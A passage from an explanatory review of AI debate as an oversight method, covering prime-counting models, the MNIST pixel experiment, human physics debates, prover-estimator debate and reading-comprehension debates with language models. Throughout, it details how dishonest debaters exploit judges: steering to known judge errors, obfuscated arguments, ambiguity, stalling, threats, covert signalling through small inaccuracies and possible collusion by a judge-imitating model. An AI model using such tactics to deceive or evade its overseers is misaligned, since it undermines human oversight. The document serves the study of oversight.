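If she does know them, she wins whenever the judge is wrong about at least one of the 20 numbers, because she can make the dispute end there. The judge is right about all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so she wins with probability

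1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

V is therefore about 59 percentage points for a debater who has to lie. The judge would still score about 95% on a test with randomly chosen numbers.

The prime-counting game lets Alice steer in this way. In the earlier debate she put the extra prime at 9, but she could just as easily have put it at 15. If she knows that the judge mistakes a composite number for a prime, she claims one prime too many and puts the extra one there. If she knows that the judge mistakes a prime for a composite number, she claims one too few.

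Bob doesn't need to know anything about the judge to play the honest strategy, since he only has to challenge whichever half Alice has lied about. But this leads him to the number that Alice chose, which the judge gets wrong, so he loses even though every challenge he makes is correct. If he also knew the judge's errors, he could sometimes win by challenging a half that Alice had counted correctly, to reach another number that the judge gets wrong. He would then be using dishonest means to defend the true answer.

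The 64% depends on the judge's errors being stable enough to learn. If the judge made random errors each time, Alice couldn't know where to steer, and her chance would fall back to 5%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might show that a system trained this way is safe, relies on this difference. In its argument, random errors should average out over training, and only systematic ones are a concern, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions.

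Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which helps if the judges make different mistakes. With three judges whose errors are independent, the majority is wrong about a given number only 0.7% of the time, and Alice's chance of winning falls from 64% to about 14%. If all three share the same misconceptions, it stays at 64%. Her chance rises with the number of possible checks, and with one judge and 100 checks she would win more than 99% of the time. The independent 5% errors are an assumption. Irving and colleagues measured an actual judge's errors in their experiment with handwritten digits.

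### What an opponent can remove

In prime counting, the argument that an opponent will expose tricks works well for any trick the opponent can show the judge. If Alice contradicts one of her earlier counts and hopes the judge has forgotten it, Bob only has to point to both figures. Even a judge who believes that 9 is prime might stop believing it if Bob could add "9 is 3 × 3". The only errors Bob can't correct are those the judge would still make after hearing everything he could say.

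Irving and colleagues also hope that honest argument will beat "misleading salesmanship", because debaters choose their own answers and so neither is assigned to fool the human.

The hypothetical judge supports this hope up to a point. Suppose Alice can give any count. If she tells the truth and Bob doesn't know the judge's errors, he has no false count to follow and can only challenge at random, so she wins 95% of the time. If she lies about a single number, she wins only 64% of the time, even with full knowledge of the judge. She could win every time by reporting the count that the judge's own beliefs imply, since every check would then favour her, but this is only five points better than telling the truth.

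Once Bob has also learned the judge's errors, he can attack a true count by steering towards any number that the judge gets wrong. A truthful Alice then wins only if the judge makes no errors.

| Alice's answer | Her win rate if Bob knows only primes | Her win rate if Bob also knows the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| The true count | 95% | 36% |
| The count implied by the judge's beliefs | 100% | 100% |
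| Value to her of knowing the judge (V) | 5 points | 64 points |

Both debaters know everything about primes in all of these cases, so studying primes further can't help either of them. When only Bob knows the judge's errors, an error rate of one number in 20 is enough to decide most debates. In self-play, the proposer also has access to whatever the critic learns about the judge. The freedom to be honest protects honesty only while the critic doesn't know the judge's mistakes or can't steer the debate to one.

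### Changing the rules to allow for errors

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute propose a fix in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They assume that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the human answers to an equal fraction of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors.

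For the primes from 1 to 20, a 5% allowance lets Bob overrule one of the judge's 20 answers. If Alice relied on a single mistake by the judge, she would now lose. But an honest Alice could no longer defend the exact count of eight, because Bob could change it by overruling one answer. She could still defend a count of at least seven. Overruling one answer would not always stop a liar, because the hypothetical judge is wrong about two or more numbers 26% of the time.

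The proposal also depends on which questions developers use to measure the error rate. People may get very few ordinary questions wrong, but trained debaters may take most of their disputes to those few. Developers can see which questions the debaters bring to the judge, but they would still have to assume that people answer enough of them correctly.

Li and colleagues restrict Alice's arguments instead. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that exactly 50 do, one mistake would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong. Bob doesn't have to know in advance which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her, and he can improve his odds by repeating the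 debate.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, but their proof, like the earlier theory, treats human judgement as the standard of truth. Their rule should still make a fallible judge harder to exploit. Alice can't steer a random choice towards the one paper the judge misreads, so she would need the judge to be wrong about many papers. An honest Alice would also sometimes lose a check because the judge made a mistake, so developers would have to allow a few losses before concluding that she had lied. The restriction rules out exact prime counting, where a single number can always change the total.

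None of these rules controls what else a debater does while winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for random computations, in which Alice reports a probability at each step and small inaccuracies don't affect who wins. She can use these inaccuracies to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each report reveals very little. Holland and colleagues suggest having the critic look for persistent deviations across several rounds, which reduces the information she can pass but doesn't eliminate it. V doesn't measure this kind of influence because it counts only wins. An honest debater counting primes can't pass extra information through its answers in this way, because each range has only one correct count.

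## Digit recognition, where debaters can query the judge

The judge in the prime-counting example made errors only because the example assumed them. The original debate proposal also contains a small 2018 experiment in which the judge actually made many errors. Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but the language models of the time were too weak, so they used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. They also had no debaters that could think better than the judge, so they gave the debaters more information. Both debaters see the whole image, while the judge sees only the few pixels they reveal.

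### The game

The judge is an image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained in advance on images showing only six pixels, picked at random from those with ink. It gives each of the ten digits a score, and with six random pixels its highest score went to the correct digit 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was correct 48.2% of the time. Random guessing would be correct about 10% of the time. They then froze both judges. Training a judge alongside the players would have required the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases that debate is for.

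In the main version, a game runs as follows.

1. One player claims the true digit and the other claims a false one.
2. They take turns revealing one inked pixel each, until the judge has seen four or six.
3. The judge scores the digits, and the player whose digit scores higher wins. The other eight scores don't count.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which Alice claims that an image of a 5 shows a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would share. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge decides on 5.

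Each player chooses its pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which plans moves by trying out many possible continuations. Neither player is a trained network. Before every move, the program runs 10,000 of these trials, called rollouts, and the judge evaluates each one. The program then reveals the pixel it explored most often. Over a six-pixel game, the players consult the judge about 60,000 times. They can therefore test each move on the actual judge before making it, and the judge doesn't remember the tests.

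### Commitment in advance

For each image, Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. Because the search involves some chance, the best of nine results would flatter the liar, so they averaged three games for each lie. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. (Without the averaging, the figures were 87.7% and 83.8%.)

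In another version, the liar does not commit to a digit. The judge picks from all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The honest player did much worse, winning 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | First to reveal | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
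| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% is the experiment's best-known result, but the two figures come from different tasks. The judge chooses among ten digits when given random pixels, but between only two in a debate with commitment. Debate without commitment is a closer comparison because the judge again chooses among ten digits. The gain there is 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, even though a liar chose half of the pixels.

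A liar who plays well gains nothing by committing to a digit, and may lose by it. If Alice can win by claiming 8, she could reveal the same pixels without claiming anything, and the judge would still score 8 above the true digit. By committing, she gives up the chance to change her story. Suppose she has revealed the bottom curve of the 5 without making a claim. Bob's pixel in the top right corner counts against a 6, but a 3 also has a curve at the bottom and ink at the top right, so Alice can now steer the judge towards 3. Bob has to rule out nine wrong digits with three pixels. If Alice has to stay with 6, one or two well-chosen pixels may be enough. Irving and colleagues connect this to their view that short debates can work because declaring an argument in advance leaves fewer arguments to cover.

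*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Kovařík and Carey, calls commitments critical to the success of debate, because a debater who describes the world as it is should find it easier to stay consistent. Debaters in the digit game make only one commitment, the digit they claim, and it still cuts the liar's wins by more than half. In a spoken debate, each new claim would add another commitment.

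Commitment also shrinks the advantage of moving second. With four pixels, an uncommitted liar loses 17 points by going first, while a committed one loses only three. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large gap between going first and going second as a warning sign that the debate probably isn't tracking the truth well. The digit results are consistent with this, since the gap is widest where the honest debater wins least often.

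### Favouring truth and relying on the judge

The honest player usually wins, even though both players depend completely on the judge to choose pixels. The search contains no information about what a 5 looks like. The honest player has the correct label and can see where the ink is, but it can learn which pixels make a convincing 5 only from the judge's scores.

Debate can therefore favour the truth without making debaters rely any less on the judge. Conversely, if a judge decided every debate by tossing a coin, knowledge of the judge would be useless, but the truth would win only half the time. It is easy to assume that the two properties go together because Go has both: debate favours the truth, and knowledge of the judge is useless because the judge only applies rules. A high win rate for honest debaters is weak evidence about whether debaters have an incentive to model the judge, so researchers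 have to test the two claims separately.

The digit experiment tests only the first claim. Irving and colleagues gave both players full access to the judge in every game, so they didn't estimate how often either player would win without it, and V, the value of judge knowledge, remains unknown. A small change to the experiment could approximate the missing win rate: one player would plan its moves using a different classifier, trained separately on the same digits, while the original judge still decided the game. The substitute would have learned just as much about digits but would have somewhat different quirks. The more the player's win rate fell, the more it had been relying on the original judge's quirks rather than on features of digits that any competent judge responds to. A large drop would be more worrying for the liar than for the honest player, because a liar's gains from those quirks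 are manipulation.

Irving and colleagues attribute the honest player's success to the images. They think an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. If so, when both players search for whatever moves the judge, the judge will tend to end up nearer the truth, because the honest player is more likely to find convincing pixels. This advantage depends on the question as well as the judge, and it can disappear even when the judge reasons quite well.

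Kovařík and Carey analyze a simplified model based on the digit game. Debaters reveal true facts one at a time to a judge who updates correctly on each fact but ignores the possibility that a debater selected it. Each debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is. They prove that the best answers are exactly those between the judge's final belief when the debater pushing it up goes first and the judge's final belief when the debater pushing it down goes first. The truth affects which answers are best only by determining which facts the debaters can reveal.

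For example, suppose the question is how likely it is that ten lamps are all on, and each lamp is on or off with equal probability. All ten are on, but each debater can reveal only three facts. The honest debater shows three lit lamps, and the opponent talks about something else. The judge hasn't seen the other seven lamps, so they put the probability that all ten are on at 1 in 128. Both debaters therefore do best by answering "less than 1%" when the right answer is 100%. Swapping their order changes nothing, so the warning sign would not reveal this failure. A judge who asked why the opponent never pointed to an unlit lamp would do better, and so would one who let each debater reveal ten facts.

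### Where lies succeeded

The judge's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but in most of the lies that beat an honest player, the liar claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9.

Irving and colleagues think the rules of the game probably caused this. Players could reveal only inked pixels, and much of the ink in a 5 falls where an 8 would also have ink. The best evidence against an 8 is a blank spot on the lower left, where an 8 would close its loop, but the honest player could not show it. If this explanation is right, choosing the lie required little knowledge of this particular classifier, since anyone familiar with handwriting might have chosen the same one. The choice of pixels to support the lie may have depended more on the classifier. The judge had trained on random pixels and was now seeing pixels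 chosen to mislead it, and image classifiers are known to be fragile in that situation. The pattern of digits doesn't measure how much the liar gained from this fragility.

One player had to be honest in this experiment, but the successful lies also matter for what debaters would do if they could choose their own claims. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if honesty beats every lie, it is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. Honesty does beat every lie on most of the images. On the remaining 11.1%, some lie beats the truth, so a player free to choose would have a reason to tell it. Whether two such players would settle on that lie depends on how the lies do against each other. For example, a false claim of 8 might beat the true answer, 5, but lose to a false claim of 3. Irving and colleagues matched lies only against the truth, so their win rates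 don't show which answers two self-interested debaters would give.

### Debaters that have to learn the judge

The debaters in the experiment didn't learn anything, because they could query the judge before each move. Irving and colleagues describe them as the limiting case of debaters that make no errors on new images. A debater in training has a harder job, because it receives one verdict per debate and has to work out from past verdicts what will win the next one.

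Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that research on debate has mostly left this problem out by assuming that the debaters already know the judge. In their model, the debaters know only a set of judges that includes theirs. In each round they get a new question, the proposer answers yes or no, the two sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody ever tells them the true answer.

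As in the PSPACE theorem, each judge implies one set of answers, so debaters who fully knew the judge could work out all the answers, given enough computing power. But they couldn't work out the judge from the answers, because two judges can imply the same answers while accepting different arguments for them. For example, one classifier might recognise a 5 by its top bar and another by its curve. A debater that knows the digit still has to learn how to prove it to its judge, so in this model even a perfectly honest debater can benefit from studying the judge.

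Competition can hinder this learning. Lechner and colleagues found cases in which opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Presumably a debater that wants to win the current round has little reason to try the argument that would reveal most about the judge. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of getting the answer right, which a trainer who doesn't know the answers can't reward directly.

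Wrong verdicts can also do more damage here than in ordinary learning. Suppose the best possible learner makes d mistakes when every verdict is correct. Lechner and colleagues show that in some cases, k wrong verdicts raise the total to at least a constant multiple of d × k. In the standard theory of learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that digit recognition is one of them. But even with commitment, the digit judge sided with the liar on about one image in nine, so a debater trained on its verdicts would get many wrong ones.

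### Evidence that nobody can fake

The digit game also guarantees that all evidence is genuine, because a liar can choose pixels selectively but can't invent one. Irving and colleagues consider some such guarantee essential. If two debaters disagree about how a coin landed and nobody reveals the coin, the judge can only go by their manner.

The guarantee is weaker in their game with photographs of cats and dogs, where human players can say whatever they like to a human judge and each can reveal only one real pixel in the whole game. One pixel is often enough to deter a lie. If Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, and if he leaves it hidden, he in effect admits that she is right. Staff at OpenAI played the game informally and found lying so difficult that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.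 They published no win rates. The players had to guess what the judge would believe, because they could not try out a sentence on the judge 10,000 times before saying it.

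## Physics questions argued before lay judges

Debaters who argue in words can do more than choose which true evidence to reveal. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI studied how a dishonest debater uses that freedom by having people play every role. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the first year of this work, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes the second.

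Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required careful thought but little calculation. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

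The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They chose this target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, not just a statistically detectable one. Early debates missed the target even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Crowdworkers often judged carelessly, so Barnes and Christiano later accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges knew little physics but were attentive and reasoned well, so a dishonest debater had fewer purely psychological weaknesses to exploit.

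### Tactics aimed at the judge

At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and the dishonest debater could often avoid answering. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer.

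Barnes told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that the problem was more fundamental than a weakness of human attention. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't know the subject can't tell which alleged mistake to pursue, however closely they listen. The debaters do know which one to pursue, so the team took the choice away from the judge. Under the new rules, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then object to parts of each other's arguments. Each debater concedes or contests the objections. The next round deals with a single contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

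A liar could still stall by steering the debate back to the same irrelevant question. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next dispute. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points by exposing it, but a liar who keeps giving up points to search a sound argument finds no mistake and loses.

Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking that breakdown did worse than one who presented their own case. The team responded by having both debaters argue at the same time. Later they also let debaters dispute whether a set of claims supported the answer, even if every claim was true.

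The scoring also had a loophole. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a liar says 99.99%, the liar's estimate looks better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins and losses with a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough that a debater who honestly says 98% does better on average.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In the iceberg debates, one liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean just the ice, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and the air inside it, whose combined displacement does not. The liar could claim to have meant only the ice if the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, and both if the honest debater denied that water would spill over. Honest debaters often failed to get this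 switch across in 250 characters to a judge who was unsure what displacement is.

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement at issue. The copy has no record of which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't choose the meaning of a term to suit its defense. For example, the honest debater could ask the copy whether "displacement" covers the air.

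- If the copy says it covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step to spilling water, which requires the total displacement to rise.
- If the copy says it covers the air too, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If the copy's answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge two that conflict.

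This questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up none of the judge's time until a debater quotes from it. The human debaters had to approximate the rule because people, unlike AI systems, are not easy to copy. When an answer surprised the questioner, they went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there.

Evasion and ambiguity both require some knowledge of the judge. Evasion depends on knowing that people lose track of questions, and ambiguity works better if the liar can guess which meaning the judge will assume. Cross-examination makes such guesses less useful, because the judge only has to compare two quoted answers instead of noticing a shift in meaning.

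However, debate works only if the judge follows the rules. Barnes told Filan that the experiments had mostly assumed this, and gave the example of a debater who ignores the question and tells the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they choose its answer. Possible defences include banning some kinds of rhetoric and having monitors watch for suspicious persuasion.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

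The rule changes didn't stop the dishonest side from making a flawed argument whose mistake the honest side couldn't find. Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, and was confident that without friction both jets would reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

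Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. They show how to build one in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. The false one is claim 1 if A is false and claim 2 if A is true, because F is false. Bob knows that one is false but can't say which. Whichever claim he disputes, Alice can support it with two new claims built in a similar way. If she split every claim this way, ten rounds would give 1,024 claims, only one of them false.

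Bob can't follow the error here as he can in prime counting. If he picks a branch at random each time, he reaches the false claim in about one debate in a thousand. Under the rules, an argument counts as sound if nobody can show a flaw in it, so Alice wins the other 99.9% of debates, even if the judge checks the last claim perfectly. Knowing the judge's habits could add at most a tenth of a percentage point to her win rate, so V is almost zero, as it is in Go, although here the dishonest debater almost always wins.

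Alice does need to know a little about the judge, namely that the judge can't check the whole argument, and her claims have to sound like an honest debater's. In a comment under the post, Barnes added that the argument only has to avoid looking suspicious to the judge. An expert might suspect that something is wrong, for example because arguments from energy usually give a cleaner solution than the one presented, but be unable to justify the suspicion to a novice.

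A judge who refused to trust any long argument could reject honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Almost every claim in an obfuscated argument is right, compared with every claim the judge checks in an honest one.

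The evidence for the problem is mainly worked examples. Barnes was pessimistic, but told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that liars can do this, and had mostly looked over arguments they had made themselves and found them convincing.

### Convincing people of truths

A reader commenting on the 2019 work worried that debate trains systems to convince people, whether or not what they argue is true. This problem might stay hidden while people could confirm the answers in some other way, and appear only when they no longer could. Another commenter shared the worry but considered it an empirical question about human psychology and training methods. In this commenter's view, debate needs only a small group of people who can judge reliably.

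That reply works well for evasion and ambiguity, where researchers can run debates, see which tricks succeed and change the rules or the judges. It works less well for obfuscation, because even a judge with no psychological weaknesses would lack the information to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Later experiments studied a further difficulty, which is that some judges already hold beliefs about the question.

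### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than find the flaw in her argument.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims.
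3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the next topic, and they repeat the process.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim.

Alice gains when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted and loses when they are wrong in the other direction. Before the last round, his probabilities count as wrong if those for the subclaims don't fit the one he gave for the claim above them.

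Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which implies that Alice's conclusion is false. Alice can't profit from the flaw because she can't find it either. Whichever subclaim she picks, Bob is probably off by only ten percentage points, or by about one point if she obfuscates again in the next round.

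A dishonest Bob can say the same about ten true subclaims. He would be only slightly wrong about each but completely wrong about the conclusion. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that if Bob's probability for every subclaim is off by at most ε, his probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. When all ten steps must hold, ρ is 10. When the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds, before it gets a useful signal. For three rounds, that means roughly 64 debates in the drug case and roughly 1,000 when all ten steps must hold.

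The guarantee has other conditions. An honest Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so she can make only a few at a time. Irving commented that Bob must also know what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of one model. Training should update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a near-best reply. Researchers have since trained language models on a version of the protocol, using reading questions.

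If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice loses just as a dishonest one does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, praised the theory but did not think it solved the original physics examples. The problem in those examples had always been to tell long, fragile, honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both.

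It also gives Bob a reason to study the judge. His last estimate is scored against human judgement, so if people would reject a true claim, he does best to give it a low probability. Charlie Steiner asked in another comment what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Bob could predict their answers, but those answers might contradict one another, and Alice could catch him either disagreeing with people or being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. Under any protocol, it can spoil even the full argument that debate is meant to stand in for.

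### What a safety case needs from people

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is built around this protocol and lists good human input among its key assumptions. It divides that assumption in two because an AI model imitating people would do most of the judging. People's systematic errors about the facts must stay within some limit, and so must the model's systematic errors about what people would say.

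Developers could test people in trial debates. In mathematics, they could compare verdicts with known answers, though good results there may not carry over to questions nobody can verify. In other subjects, they could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones, and nobody has worked out how low the error rate has to be. The imitation model might also misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. UK AISI hope to rule this out by showing that the model isn't capable of it. They limit the sketch to technical questions about AI research, where they expect less moral and emotional bias, but still consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the case.

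The iceberg trick is also possible again, because prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination. A debater could define a term differently from one subclaim to the next, and judges who see only the final claim might not notice. UK AISI hope that later protocols will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination. They also suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong, but even an honest debater would have to learn where its judges go wrong to do this well.

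## Reading questions about a text the judge cannot see

The physics judges could check claims only against their own reasoning. Later researchers added a fixed source of evidence by having debaters argue about a short story that the judge could not read. The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about texts several thousand words long. Most of the experiments use science fiction stories and the hardest questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but all got right with unlimited time. One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. When a debater quotes the story, a program marks the quotation as verified if the words appear in the text.

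### What a quotation settles

Verification should lower V, the value of knowing the judge, because it gives debaters a way to win that works on almost any attentive judge. If the question is who opened a door and the story names the person, the debater who finds that line wins, and knowing the judge adds little. As in the digit game, a liar can't invent evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) warn in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right.

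Many questions depend on more than one line, though. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about a man who has rehearsed several ways of proposing to his girlfriend. The debaters disagreed about whether he wanted to ask her to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. Both quoted his line about needing a wife "for at least a year or two", one as evidence of a long-term commitment and the other as evidence of a temporary arrangement. The program could confirm that the quote was accurate, but not which reading was right. The man also admits privately that his love is more than temporary, so it would help a debater to know whether the judge cares more about what characters say or what they feel.

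In disputes like this, verification may even raise V. Once both debaters have found the relevant lines, the verdict depends on how the judge reads them. A verification mark may also make a line quoted out of context more convincing than a bare claim.

Khan and colleagues tested an AI judge on debates in which the debaters could only quote the text, only argue, or do both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotes therefore helped the debater defending the wrong answer, and arguments are also the part of a speech that a debater can most easily adapt to a judge.

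### Debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had 19 people argue and judge, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant could write and quote twice as much. The judge chose when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were shorter and revealed about 3.5% of the story on average.

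These debaters knew a lot about what their judge was thinking. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could add comments, and both debaters saw these. A debater arguing for the wrong answer could tell which arguments were working, yet the judge still chose the right answer in most debates. But since every debater had this information, we can't tell from this experiment how much it helped them.

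The wrong verdicts give a rough idea of which tricks an opponent prevents. In 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, but honest debaters overlooked useful evidence in 11 of the 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict. An opponent made less difference to appeals to the judge's false intuitions, which contributed to seven wrong verdicts in debates (about 5% of all debates) and six in consultancies (about 6% of all consultancies). These numbers are very small, but an opponent seems better at countering concealment, which depends on knowing the story, than tricks that depend on knowing the judge.

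The judges also had few prior beliefs to exploit. In 91% of debates, their first estimate for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

### Selecting for persuasiveness

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, partly because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues tried to make AI debaters more persuasive without training them. In their main method, best-of-N sampling, the debater writes several versions of an argument, up to 16 in the main tests, and a second model picks the most convincing. The second model was GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the main AI judge and couldn't see the story in either role. The debaters could in effect test their arguments on the judge, as the players in the digit game could test their moves.

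Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament between 20 debaters and rated each on the Elo scale used for chess players. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge found the correct answer when that debater argued against a copy of itself. With highly persuasive debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In consultancy, the AI judge instead became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. With strong consultants, AI judges were right only 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

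Access to the judge's preferences therefore made verdicts more accurate with an opponent and less accurate without one. But the consultancy result is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Half of the consultants defended wrong answers, so a judge this trusting could be right at most about 60% of the time, even if it believed every honest consultant.

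Khan and colleagues also tried selecting arguments with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, while GPT-4 Turbo still judged. This resembles the substitute-judge test suggested for the digit game. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell, and stronger selection improved it less. Knowledge of the actual judge seems to have helped honest debaters more than liars, perhaps by letting them choose the relevant lines the judge would find clearest. But GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured answers in a particular position, so it may have been worse at choosing arguments. The test also measured accuracy rather than a debater's win rate against a fixed opponent, so it doesn't give a value for V.

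Khan and colleagues had already limited some of the easiest ways to exploit the judge. AI judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers rejected arguments outside a fixed range of lengths. Some judges believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to, so the researchers revised the prompts to make this less common. Without these changes, knowledge of the judge would probably have been more useful.

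When people judged these AI debates, most wrong verdicts came from how the debaters handled the story. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting. The judge's false intuitions played a part in only 5%, compared with 29% in the debates between people. Experienced human debaters may have been better than the AI models of the time at finding a judge's false intuitions, although different researchers classified the two sets of errors.

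### Training by self-play

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the debater, so it can't show what debaters learn from training. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to train versions of Claude 2 on these questions. Each debater gave one speech without seeing its opponent's. Trained debaters won more often but quoted about as much as before, and stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate.

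Arnesen and colleagues got a clearer result with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate debates by people and GPT-4, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn, one side wrote two alternative speeches. Training made the model more likely to write speeches like the one that left the judge more confident in that side's answer. The reward never depended on which answer was correct.

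The judge also needed training. An untrained GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant was trained to persuade it. Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, so that its confidence better matched its accuracy and consultants could not rely on its tendency to agree.

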